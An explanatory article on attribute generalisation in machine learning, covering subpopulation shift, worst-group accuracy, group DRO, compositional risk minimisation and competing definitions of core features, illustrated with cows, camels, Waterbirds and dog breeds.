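# Attribute generalisation: classifying inputs whose attributes never appeared in training

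## Classifiers, attributes and subpopulation shift

Attribute generalisation is the machine learning problem of correctly classifying inputs with some property, such as a breed or a background, that the training examples lacked. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, ask whether a model that learns the class "dog" only from pictures of poodles and terriers will recognise a Dalmatian as a dog. They point out that the same difficulty arises when a self-driving car meets weather that was not in its training data, or when a hospital uses a different diagnostic set-up from the one that produced the training scans.

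In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) named attribute generalisation and listed it as one of four basic ways the make-up of data can change between training and use. They described it as harder than the other three but more common in real data, and said it requires a model to learn robust core features, those tied to the label itself rather than to its usual surroundings.

### Training a classifier

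A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". The standard way to train one is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Developers collect $n$ examples with known labels $y$, choose a loss $\ell(y, f(x))$ that grows as the prediction gets worse, and adjust the model to make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)).$$

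ERM weights every example equally and doesn't take into account why a prediction is correct. If one model recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass under them, ERM scores them the same as long as both fit the training pictures equally well.

This does little harm when the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and dataset builders often make sure that they do. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of the NIST handwritten digits, which were collected from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled this data so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that data in nature does not come shuffled. Their thought experiment about cows and camels has become the standard illustration. Most photographs of cows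 show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails to recognise cows on a sandy beach.

The example of the cow on a beach comes from real photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". These few pictures illustrate the failure clearly, but they are only anecdotal evidence.

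### Attributes, groups and the worst group

An attribute is a property of an input that the label does not name and that may be distributed differently in training and test. Examples are the background of a photograph, the sex of a patient and the scanner that took an X-ray. Breed is an attribute when the label is "dog", although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to define for data of that kind. A group consists of the examples that share one label and one attribute value, such as cows on grass. Two labels and three backgrounds make six groups.

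A single accuracy figure can hide poor accuracy on some groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM until it classified the training images perfectly. On new images from the same mix it was right 97.3% of the time, but on its worst group it was right only 60.0% of the time. The average can stay high because some groups are so small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, and getting 40% of such a group wrong lowers average accuracy by about half a percentage point.

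Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model gets right, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy within any group. Adjusted accuracy is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, so a group of 56 examples counts as much as a group of 3,000. If the attributes are not recorded, group accuracies cannot be computed, and Yang and colleagues use the accuracy of the worst class instead. Relying on average accuracy is a practical concern in medicine. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how high average performance across a second hospital's patients hides a model's failure on some of them.

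Dividing a neural network into two parts helps locate the source of such a failure. All the layers but the last turn the image into a list of numbers, called its features. The final layer is linear. For each class, it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the network predicts the class with the highest total. The network might rely on the background because the features contain too little information about the animal, or because the final layer gives the background too much weight even though the features contain enough.

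On Waterbirds, poor worst-group accuracy comes largely from the final layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of the data in which background and bird type agreed in 95% of images. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with uniform grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey, so it had evidently learned a good deal about birds. That observation led to last-layer retraining, which keeps the learned features fixed and refits only the final linear layer on a small set of images where background and label are uncorrelated.

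### Subpopulation shift as a change in group weights

Groups also give a simple model of how training and test data can differ. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples within group $g$: what photographs of cows on sand look like, say. The source distribution, from which the training data come, is a mixture of these groups with weights $\alpha_g$. The target distribution, on which the model faces its test, is a mixture of the same groups with other weights $\beta_g$:

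$$P_{\text{src}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{tar}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g.$$

The weights in each set are non-negative and sum to one. In subpopulation shift, the weights change but the groups stay the same. A cow on sand looks the same in both distributions, but it may be rare in one and common in the other. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still defines the shift by the proportions of subgroups in training and test.

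*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) distinguishes a change in group weights from two kinds of shift that statisticians have studied for longer. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input does not. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. A change in group weights can break both assumptions. If more of the cows stand on sand in the target than in the source, cows look different as a class, so label shift does not describe the change. Covariate shift may not describe it either, because a blurred brown animal on sand was almost certainly a camel in the source but may as easily be a cow in the target.

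Some differences in weights barely affect accuracy. Pan and colleagues calculated adjusted accuracy for a large grid of training weights in an idealised model with two classes, one two-valued attribute and normally distributed features. Balanced training data gave 0.921. A tenth of the weightings they tried gave 0.918 or more, and some of these were far from balanced.

Since developers seldom know the target weights in advance, Yang and colleagues adopt a cautious aim from the work of Sagawa's team. The best classifier is the one whose expected loss is smallest when the target weights are the most unfavourable possible:

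$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; \sup_{\beta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{tar}}}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big].$$

The symbol $\sup_\beta$ stands for the highest loss that any choice of weights can produce. That looks like a search over infinitely many mixtures, but it reduces to a comparison of groups. Write $R_g(f)$ for the expected loss on group $g$. The loss on the target is then $\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)$, a weighted average, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. It equals that term when all the weight falls on the worst group. A model with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three groups can therefore do no worse than 0.9 under any mixture of them, and the aim becomes

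$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; \max_g \; R_g(f),$$

or, in words, to make the loss on the worst group as small as possible.

Sagawa and colleagues turned this aim into a training method, group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest of the average training losses over the groups. The method needs training examples from every group it is meant to protect. If $\alpha_g$ is zero and $\beta_g$ is not, the group still counts in the objective, but its loss cannot be estimated directly from the training data. Reweighting does not help either, because there are no examples to reweight, so a missing group poses a different problem from a rare one.

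Researchers disagree about whether subpopulation shift includes groups missing from the training data. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use the term only when the training data include every domain that appears in the test. (A domain is a source or condition of the data, such as one hospital or one region.) When the test domains are all new, they call the problem domain generalisation. They also allow for mixed cases, such as their satellite-image dataset, where the test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions. Yang and colleagues, like Santurkar and colleagues before them, use a wider sense of subpopulation shift, in which a group absent from training may appear in the test. This wider sense applies from here on.

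### Four basic types of shift

Yang and colleagues divide subpopulation shift into spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalisation. The table illustrates each type with invented counts for 600 training photographs of cows and camels. The test set is the same in every case and has equal numbers in all six groups.

| Data | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Cows on snow | Camels on grass | Camels on sand | Camels on snow |
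|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test set | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training: spurious correlation | 190 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 190 | 100 |
| Training: attribute imbalance | 145 | 145 | 10 | 145 | 145 | 10 |
| Training: class imbalance | 190 | 190 | 190 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Training: attribute generalisation, no snow at all | 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Training: attribute generalisation, no cows on snow | 150 | 150 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

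In a spurious correlation, an attribute value is correlated with a label in the training data but not in the test data. In the second row of the table, nearly all the training photographs on grass show cows, and nearly all those on sand show camels. A rule that uses only the ground correctly classifies 380 of these 400 photographs, or 95%. It correctly classifies half of the corresponding test photographs, and none of the cows on sand. An attribute shortcut is a prediction rule like this one, which uses an attribute because it is correlated with the label in the training data.

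In attribute imbalance, a background such as snow is scarce for cows and camels equally, so the link between background and label is unaffected. Because the training set contains few snowy images, the model's predictions on them tend to be less confident. Nadis gives a medical example in *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment*, an article about the work of Yang and colleagues. If a set of chest X-rays contains 100 men with pneumonia for every woman with pneumonia, a model will probably detect the disease better in men. In class imbalance, some labels are much more common than others. With a thousand healthy people for each sick one, in another of Nadis's examples, a model is biased towards the answer "healthy" whoever the patient is.

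Attribute generalisation is the case in which the count falls to zero. It has two rows because an attribute such as snow may be missing from all the training data or from only one class. Nadis's example is of the second kind: 100 men with pneumonia and no women with pneumonia, in data that may well include healthy women. If no training photograph shows snow, a model cannot learn from the data what snow goes with. If the only animals on snow are camels, by contrast, the data contain an extreme spurious correlation, because "snow means camel" holds without exception in training but is wrong for every cow on snow in the test.

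Beery and colleagues measured the effect of entirely new backgrounds using images from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations and at nine others in the same region. Its error rate on images with an animal in them was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets, so a change in class frequencies probably does not explain the gap. The exact figures reflect a 2018 network, but the comparison isolates the problem well because it tests the model on the same kinds of animals in places it had never seen.

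Real datasets seldom show only one type of shift. According to Yang and colleagues, Waterbirds combines spurious correlation with attribute imbalance and class imbalance. NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 classes of object in six contexts such as grass, rock and water, has both kinds of imbalance. In the version Yang and colleagues prepared, some pairs of class and context also have no training images.

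## What attribute generalisation means exactly

Yang and colleagues define attribute generalisation by two conditions, one on the training data and one on the test data:

$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0 \;\text{ for all } a \in \mathbb{A}^{\text{unseen}}, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) > 0 \;\text{ for all } a \in \mathbb{A}.$$

The label is $y$, and $a$ is a value of the attribute, such as snow. $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all values of the attribute, and $\mathbb{A}^{\text{unseen}}$ contains those absent from the training data. The core features, $x_{\text{core}}$, are the part of the input whose relation to the label stays the same across attribute values. Yang and colleagues treat an input as made up entirely of its core features and its attributes. A photograph of a cow on snow thus consists of the features that make the animal a cow, the snow, and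 any other attributes, such as the lighting.

The expression $p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ is the probability that a training example has attribute value $a$, given its label and core features. If this probability is zero for cows and snow, no cow in the training distribution stands on snow, whatever the cow looks like. The second condition gives photographs of cows on snow some chance of appearing in the test. The definition does not specify how common each class is.

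Both conditions concern distributions, but a finite training set can also lack a value by chance. If one photograph in a thousand shows snow, a random sample of 600 has about a 55% chance of containing none. Such a sample provides no more information about snow than one drawn from a distribution without snow. In practice, Yang and colleagues look only at the data and say that a dataset requires attribute generalisation if its test set contains any group with no training examples.

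### Missing from every class, or only from some

The formula does not specify whether the probability must be zero for every label or only for one. Yang and colleagues write that certain attributes can be "totally missing" from training, which suggests it must be zero for every label. But their check on datasets requires only one missing pair of class and attribute value. NICO++ passes this check even though each of its six contexts appears in training with at least some classes.

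Adding dogs to the cows and camels shows the difference. In the first case, the training photographs show all three animals on grass and sand, and none shows snow. The share of snowy photographs that show a cow is then 0 out of 0, so the data imply nothing about snow, and the model's predictions there depend on how its rule happens to extend to white ground. In the second case, 100 camels and 100 dogs stand on snow, but no cows do. The share is now 0 out of 200, so the data imply that an animal on snow is not a cow, which is wrong for the test.

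The second case should still be easier. The training data include both camels and dogs on snow, so the model can learn what snow looks like and that it does not determine the label. To tell those two classes apart on snow, the model has to use the animal. If it uses the animal in the same way for all three classes, it will also recognise a cow on snow. A model trained without any snow has to make a broader inference, that the ground in general is irrelevant because grass and sand are.

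This advantage shrinks as fewer classes share the attribute value. If the only snowy photographs are of camels, snow is enough to predict the label in training. At the extreme, all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) calls such a problem ill defined, because the data do not determine whether "cow" means the animal or the grass. Its experiments on spurious correlation therefore always included at least one training example that broke the correlation.

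### A missing group contributes no loss

A group with a training weight $\alpha_g$ of zero drops out of the expected training loss, $\sum_g \alpha_g R_g(f)$, however large its own loss $R_g(f)$ is. Taking the worst group instead of the average does not bring it back, because a maximum computed from training data covers only the groups that have examples:

$$\max_{g:\,\alpha_g>0} R_g(f).$$

Suppose the training data contains no cows on snow. One classifier has a loss of 0.2 on every group, including cows on snow. Another has a loss of 0.1 on every group in the training data and 3.0 on cows on snow. The second classifier scores better on both the average and the worst-group objective, although the first is far better in the worst case. More photographs from the training groups would make the estimates of 0.1 and 0.2 more precise but would not change which classifier is chosen.

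In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of standard datasets and left the test data unchanged. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first with all groups present and then averaged over the removals. Group DRO is group distributionally robust optimisation, a method from Sagawa's team, and CRM is a method that Mahajan and colleagues designed for missing groups.

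| Dataset | Label | Attribute | ERM | Group DRO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 62.3 → 43.0 | 87.3 → 42.3 | 86.0 → 78.7 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 52.0 → 39.0 | 91.0 → 67.8 | 89.0 → 81.8 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 63.0 → 60.5 | 80.7 → 63.8 | 74.7 → 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation of two sentences | Negation | 68.0 → 7.5 | 57.0 → 34.3 | 74.7 → 58.7 |
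| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Demographic group mentioned | 61.0 → 55.9 | 64.7 → 61.6 | 70.0 → 67.9 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO loses its entire 25-point lead over ERM. Some of that loss may come from less data, since one of the four removals eliminates the largest group, 73% of the training images. On CelebA, group DRO also drops sharply but stays well ahead of ERM, so balancing the remaining groups can still weaken a shortcut.

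The MultiNLI result qualifies the claim that a partly missing value is easier. MultiNLI has three labels, so when any one group is removed, each attribute value still occurs with at least two labels, yet ERM fell to 7.5%. Mahajan and colleagues explain that ERM learns to give the missing combination a probability of zero, which is correct for the training distribution. The training data may contain enough information to handle the missing group, but ordinary training does not push the model to use it that way.

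### Recombining known classes and attribute values

CRM is an attempt to extract that information. Mahajan and colleagues study what they call compositional shift, in which every class and every attribute value appears in training but some combinations do not. They also assume that the images within a group look the same in training and test, and that their distribution has the form

$$p(x \mid y, a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)} \exp\big(-E_1(x,y) - E_2(x,a)\big).$$

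$E_1(x,y)$ measures how badly image $x$ fits the label $y$, and $E_2(x,a)$ measures how badly it fits the attribute value $a$. Mahajan and colleagues call these quantities energies. The constant $Z(y,a)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The important assumption is that the label and the attribute contribute separate terms, each of which may be complicated.

Write $E(x;y,a)$ for the sum of the two energies. The sum for a missing group then follows from three groups that are present:

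$$E(x;\text{cow},\text{snow}) = E(x;\text{cow},\text{sand}) + E(x;\text{camel},\text{snow}) - E(x;\text{camel},\text{sand}).$$

On the right-hand side, the terms for sand and camel cancel, leaving those for cow and snow. If snow is missing from every class, the term $E_2(x,\text{snow})$ occurs in none of the training groups, so adding and subtracting them cannot produce it. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model can be guaranteed to generalise to exactly the combinations that can be built in this way (with weights that add up to one). With $m$ attributes of $d$ values each, counting the label as an attribute, there are $d^m$ combinations, but a random selection whose size grows only in proportion to $md + d\log d$ is very likely to be enough to build them all.

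CRM uses a classifier because estimating the distribution of whole images would be very hard. It first trains a network to predict the label and the attribute together. The network's score for "cow on sand" is the sum of a score for cow and a score for sand, adjusted for how common that group is in training and by a learned offset. CRM then treats all groups as equally common, including the missing one, and calculates new offsets from the training images. To get the probability of a cow, it adds up the probabilities of a cow on grass, on sand and on snow. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.7% with the new offsets and 55.7% with the learned ones.

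CRM kept most of its accuracy when a group was removed, though its lead over the alternatives varied. On Waterbirds, two earlier methods that also correct a classifier's scores for group frequencies reached about 75%. On CelebA, the closest competitor was 14 points behind. On NICO++, where some groups are already missing, CRM scored 40.3% against 35.3% for ERM, but with a standard error of 4.3 points the difference may be due to chance. CRM also requires someone to record the attribute of every training image, and it has no way to handle an entirely new attribute value.

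### How it differs from similar problems

Several other research problems involve test inputs unlike the training data. The table compares them using the example of a model trained on photographs of cows and camels on grass and sand, and notes any additions to those photographs.

| Problem | What is new in the test | Example | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute generalisation, value missing from every class | An attribute value | A cow on snow | "Cow" |
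| Recombination | A pairing of a known class and a known value | A cow on snow, after training that included camels on snow | "Cow" |
| Domain generalisation | A source of data | A cow photographed in another country | "Cow" |
| Zero-shot learning | A class | A yak on grass, given a description of yaks | "Yak" |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Anything unlike the training data | A cow on snow or a yak on grass | "Unfamiliar" |

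Recombination is another name for the second case of attribute generalisation. Domain generalisation overlaps with the first case. If the attribute is the hospital that took a scan and the test scans come from a new hospital, the two problems are the same. But a new domain often changes several attributes at once. Photographs from another country may differ in vegetation, weather, camera and breed of cow, and some of those values may have appeared in training.

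In zero-shot learning, the class itself is new. *PatchGen* (2026) similarly separates data shifts, such as a change of domain, from target shifts, such as new categories. A classifier that can only answer "cow" or "camel" needs outside information to identify a yak. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2025) credits Lampert and colleagues with showing that a list of the new class's attributes can supply this information. Attributes such as long hair and horns therefore help to identify a yak in zero-shot learning, whereas in attribute generalisation a cow classifier should ignore attributes such as snow.

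Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from classifying them. Given a photograph of a cow on snow, a detector succeeds if it flags the photograph as unfamiliar, without having to identify the animal, while a classifier succeeds if it answers "cow", whether or not its output shows that the background is new. A hospital might want both, since a warning about an unfamiliar scanner is useful whenever the diagnosis may be wrong.

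Fircă and colleagues also use the name "attribute generalization" for predicting a property, such as "has four legs", for kinds of object that were not in the training data. A model might learn the property from dogs and then have to recognise it in chairs. This has the same structure as the first case above, but the terms are reversed, since the property they call an attribute is the label and the kind of object is the attribute with unseen values. They took features of 1,854 object concepts from pretrained vision models and fitted a linear classifier for each of 211 properties. Their score is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, minus what guessing would achieve. For the features of SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, the score was 45.0 when they split the objects at random and 32.1 when no broad category, such as containers, appeared in both training and test. For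 Swin-V2, trained on images alone, it fell from 43.2 to 25.1. Splitting by broad category also made it harder to keep the share of positive examples equal in training and test, which may account for part of the fall.

### Unseen data shift, an earlier definition

Two years before Yang and colleagues, Wiles and colleagues had defined a narrower version of the problem. They describe an example by attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$, one of which is the label. Hidden variables, or latent factors, $z$ give rise to both the attributes and the image $x$. From this it follows that

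$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\, p(x \mid y^{1:K}).$$

The first factor is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second is what images with that combination look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that only the first factor differs between training and test data, just as the subpopulation shift model changes the weights of groups but not their contents.

In what they call unseen data shift, some value $v$ of an attribute $y^a$ satisfies

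$$p_{\text{train}}(y^a = v) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y^a = v) > 0,$$

and the training data contain at least two other values of that attribute. These probabilities do not depend on the label, so the definition covers only values missing from every class. The requirement of two other values gives the model a chance to learn that the attribute is irrelevant. If all the training photographs showed grass, nothing in them would indicate that the ground can vary while the animal stays the same.

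Wiles and colleagues list three general ways to make a model robust: resampling the training examples, creating additional training images, and learning features that suit more than one distribution of attributes. Resampling cannot supply an attribute value that the training data lack, but the other two could in principle help the model handle such a value.

They tested 19 methods on six image datasets. Four of the datasets show simple objects under controlled conditions. In dSprites, for example, the model had to name the shape of blue objects after training on red and green ones. In Shapes3D, the training images contained only two of the ten object colours. The other two datasets are Camelyon17, where the model had to detect tumours in tissue images from new hospitals, and iWildCam, where it had to identify animals at new camera locations.

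Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ranked consistently highest across all six datasets, along with simple augmentation, which randomly crops the training images and alters their colours. DANN, which trains features that do not reveal the attribute value, also did well. So did CycleGAN, which learns to convert images from one attribute value to another, though its gains were smaller than those from pretraining. That may be because it can only convert images to values that appeared in training. A high rank does not mean that a method solved the problem, only that it did better than the others.

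The two realistic datasets also departed from the overall pattern. Augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, while a vision transformer or a plain multilayer network, neither pretrained, did best on iWildCam. Augmentation seems to help when it imitates the attribute that will change. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where the unseen values were colours, but they reduced accuracy on the tissue images of Camelyon17.

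Pretraining complicates the definition because an attribute value can be absent from the task's training data but present in the images used for pretraining. ImageNet, for example, contains objects in far more than two colours. Yang and colleagues started from pretrained networks for all their image datasets except Living17, a set of 17 classes of living things, so "unseen" in most of their image tests means absent from the task-specific training.

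Wiles and colleagues also swapped the label and the attribute in dSprites. All the methods were almost perfectly accurate at naming the colour of an unfamiliar shape. Naming the shape of an object in an unfamiliar colour had been harder, although the images came from the same dataset.

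## What counts as a core feature

A feature is core only in relation to a label. In the dSprites experiments, shape was the core feature when the task was to name the shape, but an attribute when the task was to name the colour. Researchers have defined this relation in at least three ways. The definitions all separate a cow from the ground under it, but they differ when the attribute is the breed of a dog.

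### Components that stay the same within a class

Yang and colleagues describe core features as invariant components of the input that, unlike attributes, are specific to the label. They draw on Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, a study of classes in which some attributes are common and others rare. Both teams apply Bayes' theorem to the two parts of the input:

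$$P(y \mid x_{\text{core}}, a) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is how common the core features are in class $y$ compared with all inputs. The second is how common the attributes are in class $y$ compared with all classes, among inputs that share those core features. The third is the frequency of class $y$.

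Tang and colleagues give the example of tractors and harvesters, which both have wheels. Suppose 60% of the tractors in the training data stand in a field, compared with 20% of all wheeled vehicles. The second factor is 3 for a tractor in a field. A network that has learned these frequencies will triple the probability of "tractor" whenever the picture shows a field, so it may mistake a harvester in a field for a tractor.

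The same factor causes the trouble with unseen values. For a cow on snow, it is zero if only other animals stand on snow in training, and undefined if none do. A classifier that left out the second factor would avoid both problems, provided that the core features of each class have the same distribution in training and test:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x_{\text{core}} \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x_{\text{core}} \mid y).$$

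Tang and colleagues do not assume that a network can separate the core features from the attributes. They remark that if it could, selecting the right features would give the ideal classifier. The formula explains where errors come from, but it cannot be used to find the core features in a photograph.

### Core and style

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, start from the process that produces an image. Their model includes the identity of the object as well as its class. In a set of portraits, for instance, the identity is the particular person shown. Class $Y$ and identity $\text{ID}$ together determine the core features. They also influence the style features, such as pose, brightness and image quality, but so do random variation $\varepsilon$ and outside interventions $\Delta$:

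$$X_{\text{core}} = k_{\text{core}}(Y, \text{ID}), \qquad X_{\text{style}} = k_{\text{style}}(Y, \text{ID}, \varepsilon) + \Delta.$$

An image is a function of both its core features and its style features. An outside influence, $\Delta$, can change the style features but not the core features.

This definition leads to a practical test. If two pictures show the same individual, any difference between them must be a matter of style. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen therefore add a penalty to ordinary training:

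$$\min_\theta \; \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big] + \lambda \, \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f_\theta(x) \mid y, \text{id})\big].$$

The first term is the average training loss. The second is a penalty that grows when the model gives different scores to pictures of the same individual, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. One experiment trained a model to classify stick figures as children or adults. Height was the core feature and movement was the style feature. In the training images, the children moved a lot and the adults stood almost still. When the test images reversed that pattern, an ordinary network misclassified 41% of them. A network trained with the penalty misclassified 9%, although the training set of 20,000 images included only 50 pairs of pictures of the same figure. The distinction between core and style features works well here, but the experimenters had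 built it into the images.

### Stable causes of the label

The third definition comes from research on cause and effect. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a target variable $Y$ and a list of possible predictors, observed in several environments $e$. Let $S^*$ be the set of all direct causes of the target. The distribution of the target given those causes is then the same in every environment:

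$$P_e(Y \mid X_{S^*}) = P_{e'}(Y \mid X_{S^*}) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'.$$

Suppose rain and fertiliser are the only direct causes of a crop's yield. Wet and dry regions have different yields, but fields with the same rain and fertiliser have the same distribution of yields in both. Umbrella sales also predict the yield, because people buy umbrellas when it rains, but a discount on umbrellas would break that relation. The distribution of yields for a given amount of rain and fertiliser is guaranteed to stay the same only if nothing intervenes on the yield itself. If we leave out one of the direct causes, the distribution may also change between regions.

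Photographs don't fit this definition easily, because the causation usually runs the other way, from label to image. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen treat an object's class as a cause of its image, since a picture shows a cow because a cow was in front of the camera. They note that the order reverses when a person labels an existing image. The label's direct causes are then whatever the annotator responded to.

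Santurkar and colleagues formed broad classes by pooling existing ImageNet classes, so each image got its broad label from the narrower label it already had. If an annotator recognised a Dalmatian by its spots, the spots are a direct cause of its label "dog", and so count as a core feature on that second reading, even though they don't help identify other breeds.

### Two kinds of stability

The first two definitions concern how features are distributed given the label, while the third concerns how labels are distributed given the features. Stability in one does not guarantee stability in the other. For example, suppose a feature is found in 80% of cows and 20% of camels. If the two animals are equally common, 80% of the animals with the feature are cows. If camels are nine times as common as cows, only 31% are, even though the feature is just as common within each species as before.

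Conversely, a feature can fail the first definition and still separate the classes. If all the dogs in training have muzzles 6 to 8 centimetres long, the dogs in the test have muzzles of 9 to 12 centimetres, and cats never exceed 3, then the distribution of muzzle length among dogs has changed completely, so muzzle length is not a core feature by the first definition. Yet any cut-off between 3 and 6 centimetres classifies every animal correctly in both sets. The first definition is therefore stricter than classification requires. It also depends on how one describes the feature, because "a muzzle longer than 4 centimetres" is true of all the dogs in both sets and so counts as core.

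### Breed as an attribute

A background is physically separate from the object in front of it. A photographer can photograph the same cow on grass and on sand, and the Waterbirds dataset was made by pasting unaltered birds onto new backgrounds. A dog's breed can't be separated from the dog in this way, because fur, ear shape and size are parts of the animal. Changing the breed from poodle to Dalmatian would change all of them together.

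The definitions differ on how to classify a dog's breed. Tang and colleagues count anything that makes members of a class differ as an attribute, including an object's own colour, texture and posture, so by their definition a breed's visible traits are attributes. In Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's model, breed is the same in every picture of a given dog, so it belongs to the dog's identity and helps to determine the core features. Their penalty therefore does not discourage a model from relying on breed.

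| Definition | What has to stay the same | Background of a cow | Breed of a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues | The distribution of core features within a class | Attribute | Attribute, if it covers whatever varies within the class |
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen | The core features of an individual | Style | Part of the identity, so reflected in the core features |
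| Peters and colleagues | The distribution of the label given all its direct causes | Not a cause of the label | Depends on how the image got its label |

One could try to make breed a style feature by grouping all dogs together, so that the penalty applies to any difference between their scores. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tried grouping by label alone when classifying faces as male or female, using training data in which most men wore glasses and most women did not. In a test where only the women wore glasses, this brought no improvement over ordinary training, while grouping pictures of the same person cut the error from 39% to 24%. Grouping by label probably failed because a classifier that relies on glasses already gives similar scores to most men and similar scores to most women, so a penalty on differences within a class barely affects it. The penalty would also barely affect a classifier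 that relies on traits shared by all the training breeds.

### What this means for the formula

The difficulty that Yang and colleagues acknowledge with Living17, where the training and test images of each class come from different subclasses, also shows in their measurements. They calculated how strongly attributes and labels were correlated in their datasets, and how unevenly the attribute values were distributed, but left both entries blank for Living17, where it is unclear what one would label as an attribute. The entries for ImageNetBG, a test of unfamiliar backgrounds, are also blank, but only because nobody has labelled the backgrounds in its images.

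Treating the subclass itself as the attribute conflicts with the definition. Attributes should not be specific to the label. Grass can appear behind a cow or a camel, but only a dog can be a Dalmatian, so the breed determines the label in the test as well as in training. The definition also requires every attribute value to have some chance of appearing in the test, which cannot hold for every class because no cat is a Dalmatian. Each class therefore needs its own set of values. Methods such as CRM rely on recombining known classes with known attribute values, which is impossible when classes share no values.

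The boundary between core features and attributes is also unclear. If fur, ears and size all belong to the attribute, the core features are whatever dogs of every breed share, which may not be much. If they belong to the core, the core features change between training and test, so the first factor in the formula cannot be treated as fixed. Yang and colleagues then split the second factor into one term for each attribute, assuming that attributes are independent. But a breed's traits are not independent, since a Dalmatian's spots come with short hair and drooping ears.

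Tang and colleagues measured attributes that nobody has named by using a pretrained network to sort the images of each ImageNet class into six clusters and treating each cluster as an attribute value. A standard network trained on equal numbers of images per class correctly classified 57% of test images from the two most common clusters in each class and 28% of those from the two least common. The clusters clearly capture something that matters for accuracy, but they depend on the network that produced them, and a cluster in one class, such as dogs, has no counterpart in another, such as fences.

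A simpler definition avoids these problems. Write $s$ for a subclass that is missing from the training data of class $y$:

$$p_{\text{train}}(s \mid y) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(s \mid y) > 0.$$

This version describes Living17 exactly and doesn't require dividing the image into core and attribute. But it gives no reason to expect anything learned from the training subclasses to apply to the new ones. The version with $x_{\text{core}}$ does, because it assumes that part of the input stays the same.

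### Classes without a common feature

That assumption might be false if the members of a class share only overlapping resemblances, which philosophers call family resemblance. Suppose that every breed of dog had at least two of three traits (a long muzzle, drooping ears and a curled tail) and that every other animal had at most one. There would then be no single trait that all dogs had to share. The training data might contain one breed with a long muzzle and drooping ears, and another with drooping ears and a curled tail. Drooping ears would look like a core feature of dogs until the test included a breed with a long muzzle, a curled tail and upright ears.

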